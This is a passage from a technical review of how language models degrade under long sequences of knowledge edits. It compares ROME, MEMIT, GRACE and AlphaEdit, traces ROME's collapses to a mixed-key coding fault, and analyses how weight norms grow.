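Lin and colleagues used ROME to edit the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. The larger model declined less in code and in languages other than English, but the two declined similarly on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Lin's team suggests that the edited facts lie closer in the weights to the knowledge these two benchmarks test, but did not test this explanation. Using MEMIT, Gupta and colleagues found instead that the smaller model, GPT-2 XL, withstood more than twice as many edits as GPT-J. We can't predict from these comparisons how a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would respond.

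The evidence that instruction tuning helps is also mixed. After 100 MEMIT edits, the base version of Llama-2-7B had lost about a third of its arithmetic score, while the chat version had lost only a tenth. With Mistral-7B, the result depended on the editor. After 100 ROME edits, the base version scored zero on MMLU and the tuned version scored 18.8%. After 100 MEMIT edits, the tuned version scored zero and the base version still scored 24.6%.

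The ROME results for the Llama chat model are hard to use. After a single edit, the chat and base models both score 15.3% on arithmetic, although the chat model started at 20.3%, and most of their later scores are also nearly the same. Lin and colleagues found that tuning gave some protection on MMLU and CommonsenseQA but none on code or multilingual questions.

### Safety scores after editing

Li and colleagues also report that a few dozen edits can compromise a model's safety. They used TruthfulQA, which contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can recognize hateful statements. After 20 ROME edits, the tuned version of Mistral-7B had lost about half a percentage point on TruthfulQA, too little to distinguish from chance with so few questions. After 50 edits, its score fell from 39.2% to 26.4%. It had also lost 12 points on MMLU by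 then, so the TruthfulQA drop may be part of a general decline.

After 100 MEMIT edits, the chat version of Llama-2-7B had fallen from 30.2% to 24.7% on TruthfulQA, while its MMLU score was within half a point of the original and its arithmetic score had fallen by less than two points. The edits seem to have damaged truthfulness before they did much damage to general knowledge. This is only one series of edits to one model, but the pattern is worrying for anyone who relies on general benchmarks to monitor safety.

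The ToxiGen scores cannot support a similar conclusion. Collapsed models often scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67%. These figures add up to 100%, as one would expect if a model gave the same verdict on every statement. The base version of Mistral-7B saw its score rise from 42.5% to 56.7% after 100 ROME edits, even though it then scored zero on all four general benchmarks. Li and colleagues attribute such rises to the disruption of the model. Neither test includes requests for dangerous instructions, so the study does not show whether accumulated edits weaken a model's refusals.

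### GRACE, which leaves the weights alone

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method designed for long series of corrections. GRACE attaches a list of keys and values to one layer of the model. For each correction, it stores the layer's input for the faulty prompt as the key, sets a radius around that key, and trains a replacement for the layer's output as the value, in 100 small steps. When a later prompt produces an input within the radius of the nearest key, that key's value replaces the layer's normal output. Otherwise the original model runs unchanged.

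A new correction may land close to an old key. If both have the same answer, GRACE widens the old key's radius to cover the new prompt. If their answers differ, it adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. Edits can therefore still interfere with each other, but the interference narrows the range of prompts each edit covers without damaging the weights. Deleting the list restores the original model.

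Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to edit GPT-2 XL with corrections to 1,392 biography sentences, many of them invented. They measured the damage by the model's perplexity on ordinary web text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting what comes next. Perplexity went from 15.98 to 15.84 with GRACE, but rose to 30.28 when they made the same edits with ROME. GRACE's list needed 1,341 keys, almost one for every correction, but only 137 for 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model.

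Lin and colleagues tested GRACE on Llama-2-7B. After 100 edits, all eight benchmark scores matched those of the unedited model, and the model reproduced 99.8% of the new facts. When they reworded the question, it gave the new answer only 30.2% of the time. For example, a model that had learned the answer to "Who is the CEO of Apple?" could fail on "Who leads Apple as CEO?"

Widening the radius helps with rewordings but brings back the damage. Lin and colleagues varied it while applying GRACE to the model's 20th layer:

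| Radius | Reworded questions | CommonsenseQA | Multilingual questions | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 44.1 | 26.8 | 15.8 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 45.0% | 44.1 | 23.0 | 15.2 | 46.8 |
| 10 | 52.1% | 39.7 | 22.8 | 15.2 | 46.8 |
| 20 | 97.3% | 12.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 46.2 |

With a large radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output even for prompts unrelated to any correction. This may be why Li and colleagues, using the settings of a public editing toolkit, saw GRACE fail within 100 edits even though it changes no weights. The layer also matters. Early in the network, the signals for different prompts are still similar, so unrelated prompts fall inside the radius more easily. When Lin and colleagues moved GRACE to the tenth layer and set the radius to 10, the model could no longer write working code and its MMLU score fell to 23.1. The explanation that unrelated prompts fall inside the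 radius fits both results, but neither group tested it on the other's setup.

Storing edits outside the weights also makes a model slower to run. Li and colleagues point out that the extra components prevent the use of standard software for running models quickly. Llama-2-7B completed the MMLU test in 103 minutes with one such package and in 840 minutes without it. The list of stored edits takes more memory and more time to search as it grows.

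### Why the failure points differ so widely

The number of edits before failure depends on much more than the method. MEMIT makes this clearest, because three of the studies applied it one fact at a time:

| Study | Model | Source of facts | Result with MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | Abrupt break at about 4,000 edits |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-J | CounterFact | Abrupt break at about 1,400 |
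| Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | CounterFact | Small losses at 100, zero by 500 |
| Li and colleagues | Mistral-7B | CounterFact | Almost intact at 50, severe loss by 100 |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | ZsRE | Intact at 10, large loss by 20 |

GPT-J and Llama-2-7B are about the same size, so size cannot explain the gap between them. Llama-2-7B also failed much sooner for Lin and colleagues than for Li and colleagues, a difference that the model itself cannot explain. The choice of facts may be one reason. Gupta and colleagues regard CounterFact, with its false facts, as the harder collection, yet here the ZsRE facts did more damage. Edits based on the same collection can also differ in difficulty. Gu and colleagues, for example, also used ZsRE, but with plausible alternative answers generated by another model.

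Chance probably plays a large part in when a model fails. In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, ROME's failure point varied about tenfold between random samples from the same collection. Li and colleagues used one fixed random seed, and Lin and colleagues used one set of 100 facts, so their failure points could have been quite different with another seed or set of facts. The failure points are also approximate. Li and colleagues tested their models at 100 and 500 edits but not in between, so a collapse at edit 101 would look the same as one at edit 499.

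The choice of layer can change the result just as much. When Lin and colleagues used ROME on layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, the model's CommonsenseQA score fell only from 49.6% to 46.3% after 100 edits. With layers 5, 10 and 15, the model had deteriorated severely after 20 edits.

Models degrade more when more facts are edited and, for a given number of facts, when the edits are applied in more separate steps. This explains why two studies of batch size got opposite results. Gu and colleagues found that larger batches generally did more harm, but they applied a single batch and enlarged it, which also increased the number of facts. Lin and colleagues divided the same number of facts into batches of different sizes, so larger batches meant fewer successive changes to the weights, and they found that larger batches did less harm.

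The same failure can produce different MMLU scores, depending on how answers are scored. Li and colleagues had the model write out its answer, so a model that wrote nothing usable scored zero. Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the four options. This method always selects an option, so a ruined model scored about 25%, which is chance level.

Lin and colleagues' CommonsenseQA results show how misleading a benchmark score can be. They counted the first fragment of the model's output as its answer. When they edited layer 30 with ROME, the score fell to zero after 14 edits and then climbed back to about 45% by the fiftieth. By then the model could again begin its output with the letter of an answer, often the right one, but it still could not write a coherent sentence after it.

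## Experiments on single edits that destroy a model

When a model breaks abruptly at one edit, the cause may be that edit or the hundreds before it. To test this for ROME, Gupta and colleagues took each fact at which their models had broken and inserted it as the first edit to an unedited model. The model still broke, even though these edits counted as successes by the usual test.

They also measured how far each edit moved the layer from its original weights, dividing the distance by the number of neurons in the layer. The average was $3.339 \times 10^{-4}$ for disabling edits and $8.156 \times 10^{-7}$ for normal ones, a ratio of about 400. MEMIT's breakdowns did depend on the earlier edits. Editing the fact at which a long sequence had failed caused no collapse when that edit came first.

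Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, reached a similar result for ROME using a different method. They made 1,024 edits to GPT-2 XL and to GPT-J, and after each one used ROME again to restore the old answer. A perfect editor would also restore the original weights, so any remaining difference is damage. The damage grew in small steps interrupted by large jumps, and in informal trials the jumps occurred at the same facts even when the order changed. Without those facts, the damage was much smaller but still grew steadily.

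### A search through every CounterFact edit

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024, *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*) measured how common such edits are by making each of CounterFact's 21,919 edits on a fresh copy of the model. They tested GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and a limited form of fine-tuning, and repeated the experiment with 10,000 ZsRE facts. Running benchmarks after every edit would have taken far too long, so they measured perplexity on 50 sentences, which still took about 43 days on one graphics processor.

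Yang and colleagues counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. The unedited models had perplexities below 70. ROME edits using facts from CounterFact caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B, or between 0.1% and 0.4% of the edits. Edits using facts from ZsRE caused none. Many of the same facts broke both GPT models, and the combined set, named HardCF, has 107 facts.

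In the two GPT models, the subject of a destructive edit was nearly always a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "France" or "Minecraft". In Llama-2-7B it was usually a name ending in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." Adding a true fact can also destroy a model. After a single edit stating that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, GPT-J's score for predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero, and its score on a two-option test of physical common sense fell from 75% to 55%.

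### Perplexity as an alarm

Perplexity, which Hartvigsen and colleagues used to test GRACE, has an exact definition. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th of *N* tokens in a text, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. To check that perplexity tracks wider abilities, Yang and colleagues produced 23 edited versions of each model. Twenty had perplexities spread between the original model's and 1,000, and three had perplexities far above 1,000. On the three tasks given to every model, scores fell as perplexity rose, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 1.00 in absolute value (1 would mean that every rise in perplexity came with a lower score). On two question-answering tests given only to Llama-2-7B,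 the correlations were weaker, at 0.59 and 0.72, because scores reached their minimum early.

The usual editing measures were much worse at detecting collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Its locality score was perfect, yet the model's perplexity rose to 6,275 and its common-sense score dropped nearly to chance. Another edit changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto. Its locality score was zero, but the model's perplexity and common-sense score remained intact. Locality is measured on a few unrelated questions, which a broken model can still happen to answer correctly.

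### Sequences of hard and ordinary edits

Yang and colleagues then applied all 107 HardCF edits in sequence and, in a separate run, 107 ordinary CounterFact edits. In the HardCF run, the model collapsed within 60 edits for nearly every combination of editing method and model. GPT-2 XL did not collapse under MEMIT, but only 23 of the 107 edits took effect. GPT-J did not quite collapse under fine-tuning, although its perplexity rose fivefold.

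| Llama-2-7B after 107 edits | Perplexity, ordinary facts | Perplexity, hard facts | MMLU subset, ordinary facts | MMLU subset, hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 37 | 37 | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 2,170 | 2,120 | 27.7% | 23.9% |
| MEND | 44,600 | 40,700 | 25.6% | 23.0% |
| ROME | 37.5 | 1.19 × 10¹¹ | 36.8% | 25.4% |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 68,500 | 28.3% | 24.7% |

ROME's collapse on the hard facts is weak evidence about accumulation, since many of those edits destroy a model by themselves. MEMIT's collapse is better evidence, because single MEMIT edits don't seem to disable a model, but a few dozen hard ones in succession still destroyed GPT-J and Llama-2-7B.

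MEMIT's results on ordinary facts also show that a perplexity limit of 1,000 identifies ruined models but misses serious partial losses. ROME preserved the model's capabilities on these facts and MEMIT did not, although Yang and colleagues conclude that both did. With MEMIT, the score on the MMLU subset fell most of the way to chance (25%), and the score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. Perplexity nearly tripled but reached only a tenth of the limit. A developer could catch such losses better by watching for any clear rise above the starting value. The test sentences are also ordinary English, so perplexity may not show whether the model has lost an ability such as refusing dangerous requests.

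### Two keys in one formula

Two groups working independently traced ROME's disabling edits to its program code: Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. ROME's published formula uses the same key throughout, an average over several random openings placed before the subject. The released code used this averaged key in some places and, in others, a bare key computed from the prompt without any opening. Writing $\bar{k}$ for the averaged key and $k_u$ for the bare one, Gupta and colleagues give the change that the code actually made as

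$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk_u)\,(C^{-1}\bar{k})^T}{\bar{k}^T C^{-1} k_u}$$

The denominator is a kind of squared length when the same key is in both positions, so it is always positive and is small only if the key is small. If the two keys differ, the denominator measures their overlap. This can be close to zero even when both keys are large, and dividing by it then makes the change enormous.

Multiplying $\Delta$ by $k_u$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v - Wk_u$, so the bare prompt still produces the intended value and the edit passes its own test, however large the change is. A large change does, however, damage the outputs for other keys.

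A matrix with two weights shows the effect. Let $C$ be the identity matrix again, let $W$ start at $(0, 0)$, and suppose the layer should output 1 for the subject. Let the averaged key be $(1, 0)$ and the bare key be $(0.01, 1)$, so their dot product is only 0.01.

| Keys in the formula | New $W$ | Output for the bare key (wanted: 1) | Output for the averaged key (wanted: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, as in the original code | (100, 0) | 1 | 100 |
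| Averaged key throughout | (1, 0) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Bare key throughout | (0.01, 1) | 1 | 0.01 |

The mixed version gives the right answer for the bare prompt, but its output is a hundred times too large when the same subject appears later in a text. It also disturbs every other key that uses the first direction. Using either key consistently keeps the change small, but then the edit works in only one of the two positions.

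Measurements from real models fit this account. Yang and colleagues found that edits that caused collapse in GPT-2 XL had an average denominator of 0.04, compared with 9.60 for normal edits, and a numerator only about twice as large. These figures imply changes several hundred times larger than normal, in line with the distances Gupta and colleagues had measured.

### Why the first word is different

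The code mixed the bare and averaged keys in every edit, but most edits did no obvious harm because the two keys are usually similar. They differ greatly when the subject is the first token of the prompt. In these models a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the first token receives information only from itself, and its key is quite different from the keys of later tokens. The averaged key is not unusual in this way because a random opening always precedes the subject.

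Yang and colleagues checked this by putting random text in front of the problem prompts, which made the bare keys look normal. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B avoid the problem because their software adds a marker before the user's text, so the subject never comes first. When Yang's team removed the marker, these models collapsed on the same facts as the GPT models. It remains unclear why the first token's key is so unusual. Its position code seems to contribute, but replacing it with the second token's code reduced the damage only in GPT-2 XL, not in GPT-J. No one has explained why a final full stop causes the same problem in Llama-2-7B either.

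Hu and colleagues instead think that ROME edits the wrong layer for certain facts, where the subject's key is extremely weak, so their method chooses a layer for each fact. After 1,024 edits to GPT-J, their method had a combined score of 14.6 out of 100, compared with 8.7 for ROME, so it helped but did not keep the model in good condition.

The two diagnoses may partly describe the same thing. All nine facts that Hu and colleagues list as causing jumps in GPT-J have a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that in the early layers of GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens vary about as much as other keys, and that they cluster tightly only after about layer 8, so moving an edit to an early layer may avoid the mismatch. But using one key consistently prevents the collapse without moving the edit, so the choice of layer alone does not cause it.

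### Results after the correction

The correction is to use the averaged key everywhere, as the published formula does. Gupta and colleagues call the corrected method r-ROME, and Yang and colleagues call it C-ROME. When Yang and colleagues applied it to single edits that had previously caused collapse, the highest perplexity of any edited GPT-2 XL fell from 26,085 to 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model.

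However, most of these edits no longer worked. Only 5% succeeded in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama-2-7B, for the reason shown in the second row of the two-weight example. Putting a random opening before the test prompt raised success to 100% in both GPT models and 91% in Llama-2-7B, although most reworded questions still failed. A developer can't expect users to begin their questions with random text, so for these subjects the correction mostly replaces a destroyed model with a failed edit. That is still a great improvement, because an ordinary test can detect a failed edit.

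The evidence for long sequences comes from *Rebuilding ROME*. *Rebuilding ROME* reports 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, made first on separate copies of the model and then in succession on one copy. It also tests p-ROME, a variant that always uses the key computed without added prefixes.

| GPT-J, 5,000 CounterFact edits | New answer preferred | Same, reworded question | Neighbouring facts correct |
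|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, separate copies | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| r-ROME, separate copies | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| Original code, in sequence | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| r-ROME, in sequence | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |
| p-ROME, in sequence | 99.9% | 94.1% | 52.6% |

With r-ROME the sudden collapse disappeared, and the model retained nearly all of the new facts. But its accuracy on neighbouring facts was still 21 points lower after the sequence than after separate edits, and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Gupta and colleagues write in their main text that the correction allows large-scale editing "without loss of performance", but they acknowledge in their limitations section that performance on other tasks still declines at scale and that the weight changes keep growing. The table supports the more cautious statement. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing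 for Language Models* finds a similar decline in a newer model, an eight-billion-weight Llama-3, whose general abilities fluctuate and tend to fall as edits with traditional methods accumulate.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the diagnosis on a few new examples in GPT-2 XL. Editing the sentence "China is located on the continent of" raised perplexity fiftyfold with the original code, and every measure returned to normal with r-ROME. EasyEdit, a widely used public library of editing methods, now includes both the old version and the corrected one, so a recent result for "ROME" may still come from the faulty code. Using this library, Singh (2026) reports in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* that ROME lost every earlier edit within 25 steps in GPT-2 XL. Without knowing which version produced this result, we can treat it only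 as weak evidence about the method itself.

Much of ROME's sudden collapse in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J therefore came from an avoidable programming fault rather than a general limit on how often a model can be edited. The fault does not explain every collapse, because long sequences of MEMIT edits also end in sudden collapse, even though MEMIT's formula has no such denominator. Lin and colleagues also saw Llama-2-7B deteriorate badly under ROME edits from ZsRE, a dataset in which the search for disabling edits found none.

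### What a set of hard edits cannot measure

HardCF contains only facts that had already broken a model when edited, so collapse on it doesn't show how often editing fails in ordinary use. The full CounterFact collection gives a better estimate. In GPT-J, 85 of its 21,919 edits were disabling, or about one in 260. If edits are drawn at random from this collection, a sequence of 100 has roughly a one in three chance of including at least one disabling edit, and a sequence of 1,000 has a 98% chance. This may be why ROME's breaking point varied so much between samples in the earlier experiments. If so, the models collapsed because longer sequences were more likely to include a disabling edit, rather than because damage accumulated.

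Even that estimate applies only to CounterFact. Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write new facts about well-known one-word subjects, with the subject at the start of the prompt. Of these 1,392 facts, 469 broke GPT-2 XL when each was inserted on its own with ROME, about a hundred times the rate in CounterFact. Those 469 became another hard set, HardEdit, which has the same selection problem. The wording of the prompt matters as much as the choice of subject. Benz and colleagues edited "The capital of Germany is" without harm, but Hu and colleagues list a prompt that begins with "Germany" among those that caused a jump in damage. Someone using the original code to update facts about countries and large companies could have met disabling edits constantly or never, depending on where the sentence template put the name.

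## Mathematical analyses of how damage builds up in the weights

The corrected version of ROME no longer destroys a model with a single edit, but long sequences of edits still damage neighbouring facts, and the weight changes keep growing. Several research groups have analysed the edited matrix mathematically to find out why. Some conclude that the accumulated change becomes too large, others that it disturbs directions the model depends on, and each diagnosis has led to a remedy. Because the proofs cover only the matrix, experiments are needed to show whether a given change makes the model lose an ability, and these experiments all used models with about eight billion weights or fewer.

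### Three ways to treat earlier edits

Liu and colleagues divide editing methods by how they treat the edits already in the weights. A history-agnostic method does not account for them. ROME and MEMIT are history-agnostic when they edit one fact at a time, because their formulas do not protect the keys of earlier edits. A history-regularised method adds those keys to the protected set, so each new edit must also disturb the earlier ones as little as possible. A batch-equivalent method produces the same weights after every step as solving for all the edits so far in one batch.

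AlphaEdit, published in 2025, is the best-known history-regularised method. It also confines each change to directions that the sampled old keys do not use. Suppose a matrix has two weights and all the old keys lie along (1, 0). AlphaEdit can then change only the second weight. To lower the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6, it lowers the second weight by 0.75, and the output for every old key stays exactly the same. The change fully affects any ability that depends on the second weight but has no key in the sample. In a real layer, the sampled keys use every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit has to treat weakly used directions as unused, which makes its protection only approximate.

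### How fast the weight norm can grow

Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) for each of the three treatments. $C_r$ is the largest gap between the layer's output and an edit's target value, and $C_k$ is the size of the largest key. The other two constants describe how well the keys cover the available directions. $\lambda_{\min}$ is how much the old keys use the direction they use least, and $\alpha$ is the lowest average use of any direction by the old and new keys.

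| Treatment of earlier edits | Maximum growth of the norm after $t$ edits | Increase in that maximum from 100 to 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | $\dfrac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t$ | 100-fold |
| History-regularised | $\dfrac{C_r C_k}{\alpha}\,(1+\ln t)$ | 1.8-fold |
| Batch-equivalent | $\dfrac{C_r C_k}{\alpha}$ | none |

If a method does not account for earlier edits, every new change to the matrix has the same maximum size. That size depends on $s$, the strength of the new key relative to the old ones, through $s/(1+s^2)$, which is at most one half. Later changes need not be smaller than earlier ones, so $t$ edits can move the matrix $t$ times as far as one edit.

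Including the earlier keys enlarges the protected set with each edit, which reduces the maximum change. The maximum at the $t$-th edit is $1/t$ of the maximum at the first, so relative to the first, the maxima over $t$ edits add up to $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/t$, which is at most $1 + \ln t$. This bound rises only from 5.6 at 100 edits to 10.2 at 10,000.

A batch-equivalent method in effect makes one change to the original weights. Adding facts increases the pressure to change the matrix, but the protected set also grows and limits the change in the same proportion, so $t$ cancels out.

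Some methods, including RECT, trim each change after another method computes it. Under the theorem, trimming leaves the other method's growth rate the same, because it makes each change smaller but does not alter how the changes add up.

### What the bounds leave open

A bound may be far above anything that happens in practice. Liu and colleagues use a single weight to show that growth can be as fast as their bounds allow. The weight starts at 0, the key is always 1, and every edit treats the output as 1 too low. The first three rows below follow their example, weighting the old knowledge as much as one new edit. The last row uses MEMIT's normal setting, which weights it as much as 15,000 new edits.

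| Number of edits | History-agnostic | History-regularised | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |
| 10,000, old knowledge weighted as in MEMIT | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The two growing columns depend on the artificial condition that edits keep treating the output as too low after it has passed 1. MEMIT's ordinary formula measures the gap from the current weights, so in this example the gap would shrink with each edit and the output would settle at 1. ROME fits each new fact exactly, so the output would reach 1 at the first edit, leaving no gap for later edits to correct. A real series of edits produces linear growth only if new facts keep bringing full-sized gaps that push in the same direction. The theorem therefore establishes a worst case, and experiments are needed to measure the actual damage.

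The three methods hardly differ in the last row of the table, yet in practice history-agnostic MEMIT fails within a few hundred single edits. This is probably because a real matrix has thousands of directions, and the editing formula steers each change towards those that old keys use least. Old knowledge constrains changes only weakly in those directions, as in the upper rows.

The formulas for the history-regularised and batch-equivalent methods are also closer than their bounds suggest. The batch-equivalent rule is

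$$\Delta_t = \Delta_{t-1} + (r_t - \Delta_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^T A_t^{-1}, \qquad A_t = \lambda C + \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^T$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the total change since release and $r_t$ is the gap for the new fact, measured from the original weights. The history-regularised rule lacks only the term $\Delta_{t-1}k_t$, which is the effect that the accumulated change already has on the new key. Subtracting it leaves the part of the gap that is still open. An editor that measured the gap from its current weights would already have subtracted this term, and with the same keys and target values the two rules would coincide. So the advantage of the batch-equivalent rule comes from how it measures gaps and chooses targets. Both rules keep the same record of earlier keys.

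All the bounds assume that keys and gaps never exceed a fixed size, an assumption that fails when a model is close to collapse. With history-regularised MEMIT, the weight norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, much faster than logarithmically. Liu and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the theorem, because $C_k$ and $C_r$ can grow along with the weights. The theorem therefore covers the slow drift before a collapse but not the collapse itself. If larger weights produce larger gaps, and larger gaps produce larger changes, each increase in the weights leads to further increases. The batch-equivalent method avoids this in the main experiments because it takes every key and gap from the original model, which never changes.

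### Ten thousand edits, one at a time

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B by making 10,000 successive edits from CounterFact and, separately, from ZsRE. They built history-agnostic, history-regularised and batch-equivalent versions of each of three editing methods, MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit. The history-agnostic versions typically deteriorated after a few hundred edits and the history-regularised ones after thousands, while the batch-equivalent versions remained usable to the end. The weight norms grew fastest with the history-agnostic versions and slowest with the batch-equivalent ones. When the norm rose sharply under history-regularised MEMIT, the model's accuracy at classifying film reviews fell sharply.

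The results for batch-equivalent MEMIT on Qwen3-8B show what remained of the damage:

| Qwen3-8B | New answer given | Same, reworded question | Locality | MMLU | Norm of layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 1,000 edits | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% | 170 |
| CounterFact, 5,000 edits | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% | 193 |
| CounterFact, 10,000 edits | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% | 212 |
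| ZsRE, 1,000 edits | 94.8% | 89.1% | 38.2% | 73.5% | 168 |
| ZsRE, 5,000 edits | 93.4% | 86.7% | 37.8% | 74.5% | 187 |
| ZsRE, 10,000 edits | 90.9% | 84.5% | 37.2% | 70.5% | 208 |

The fall in success from 98.8% to 91.3% comes from the number of facts, not from editing them in sequence. When Liu and colleagues put all 10,000 CounterFact facts in as one batch, success was also 91.3% and the locality score was unchanged. Even a perfect sequential method would therefore become somewhat less successful as facts accumulate.

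All the benchmark scores are whole or half percentage points, which suggests that each test had 200 questions. If so, the drop in MMLU would be only four questions, too few to distinguish from chance. The study gives no error bars, on the grounds that randomness is not significant in this field, but ROME's breaking point varied about tenfold between random samples in experiments by Gupta and colleagues.

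Layer 4's norm rose by a quarter, and the norms of the other four edited layers rose by 4% to 12%. This growth is compatible with a constant bound, because the norm may start well below the bound. In the single-weight example with MEMIT's setting, 10,000 edits take the weight only 40% of the way to its limit. Layer 4's norm also grew more slowly over time, by 7 units in the second thousand edits and 3 in the last thousand.

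### What a locality of 8.8% means

The locality score in Liu and colleagues' study cannot be the share of unrelated answers that stay the same after editing, although they describe it in roughly those terms. An unedited model would score 100% on that definition. SERAC scored 21.6%, even though it leaves the original weights alone and failed to insert any of 10,000 facts into Llama-3-8B, so its answers to unrelated questions should match those of the unedited model. A locality of 8.8% therefore does not necessarily indicate a ruined model.

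The measure evidently counts an answer only if the model's most probable output matches the dataset's reference answer. Even an unedited model's most probable output is often different. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and reports a score of 38.9% on ZsRE for unedited Llama-3-8B. Older CounterFact experiments reported figures near 80% because they checked only whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer.

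The losses in locality are small when measured against SERAC. After 10,000 edits with batch-equivalent AlphaEdit, locality was 20.8% in Llama-3-8B, and in GPT-J it was 11.9%, compared with 12.5% for SERAC. Liu and colleagues give no locality score for Qwen3-8B before editing, so the loss over the first 1,000 edits is unknown. Over the next 9,000, the score fell by more than a fifth, from 11.3% to 8.8%, which is better evidence of gradual damage than the change in MMLU.

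The same comparison helps in choosing between editing the weights and storing corrections outside them. In Llama-3-8B, GRACE, which stores corrections outside the weights, reproduced all 10,000 facts in their original wording but only 13.8% when the question was reworded. Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit reproduced 92.5% in the original wording and 71.4% when reworded, with a loss of less than one point of locality.

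### Rounding errors and links between layers

The equivalence is mathematically exact, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Liu and colleagues compared three implementations of the same batch-equivalent rule. The fastest carries both the weights and the inverse matrix $A_t^{-1}$ forward between steps, so each rounding error enters the next calculation. After 10,000 CounterFact edits with this implementation, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer in 81.2% of cases, ten percentage points below the batch result. Recomputing the inverse at every step, but still carrying the weights forward, raised this to 88.2%. The implementation that also recomputed the weights from the original matrix each time matched the batch result exactly.

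The most accurate form of sequential editing therefore discards the current weights at each step and calculates new ones from the original matrix and two running sums. The sums have a fixed size, so the editor doesn't need to store old edits. The published running time for 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B is nine hours, compared with 15 to 18 for ordinary MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit. However, that figure is for the fastest program, which was also the least accurate.

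The equivalence also requires the keys and gaps to stay fixed. This is possible if the method edits one layer or treats several layers as independent problems, as the main experiments did. MEMIT's procedure breaks this condition because editing one layer changes the keys in later ones. Liu and colleagues also tested their rule with this procedure. Success on CounterFact was 89.7% with target values from the original model and 93.8% with target values from the edited one, compared with 92.1% for a single MEMIT batch. On ZsRE, targets from the edited model gave 98.3%, seven points better than the batch. The rule therefore still works well in practice, although the equivalence is no longer guaranteed. Sequential edits can outperform the batch because the batch solution is optimal for MEMIT's formula, which doesn't guarantee the best editing results.

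### How long AlphaEdit lasts

Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B on CounterFact. Ma and colleagues used AlphaEdit to insert 20,000 ZsRE facts into the same model, which still gave the new answer in 86.1% of cases. However, they used a different dataset and inserted the facts 100 at a time, so the weights changed only 200 times.

AlphaEdit did much worse in other tests. After 20,000 edits from FEVER, a collection of claims to judge true or false, its success rate in Llama-3-8B was 6.4%. In Mistral-7B, it scored zero on every measure with all four collections that Ma and colleagues tried. A model could also be severely damaged even when the success rate was acceptable. After 17,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes to an online database, Llama-3-8B gave 63.2% of the new answers, but its accuracy on questions that combine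 two facts had fallen from 26.4% to 0.01%.

### Singular directions and PRUNE

The weight norm does not distinguish between changes of the same size. To see where a change falls, researchers break the matrix into separate channels. Each channel picks out one pattern in the input, multiplies the amount of that pattern by a fixed strength, and produces a corresponding pattern in the output. The input patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the output patterns, so the channels do not overlap. Mathematicians call the patterns singular directions and the strengths singular values. Every matrix can be broken down this way, and the directions of its strongest channels are called dominant.

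*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2025) introduced PRUNE, a method based on a matrix's condition number, which is the strength (singular value) of its strongest channel divided by that of its weakest. When this number is high, a small error can have a large effect relative to the signal it disturbs. The argument for PRUNE is that the condition number rises as edits accumulate and that stored knowledge becomes more sensitive to disturbance. PRUNE therefore shrinks the largest singular values of the accumulated change.

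The condition number is an incomplete measure of damage. If two channels have strengths 10 and 1, swapping those strengths leaves it at 10, although the matrix then does something quite different. Tripling every weight also leaves it unchanged. Liu and colleagues also object that the analysis behind PRUNE considers individual edits and does not follow the matrix through a series of edits.

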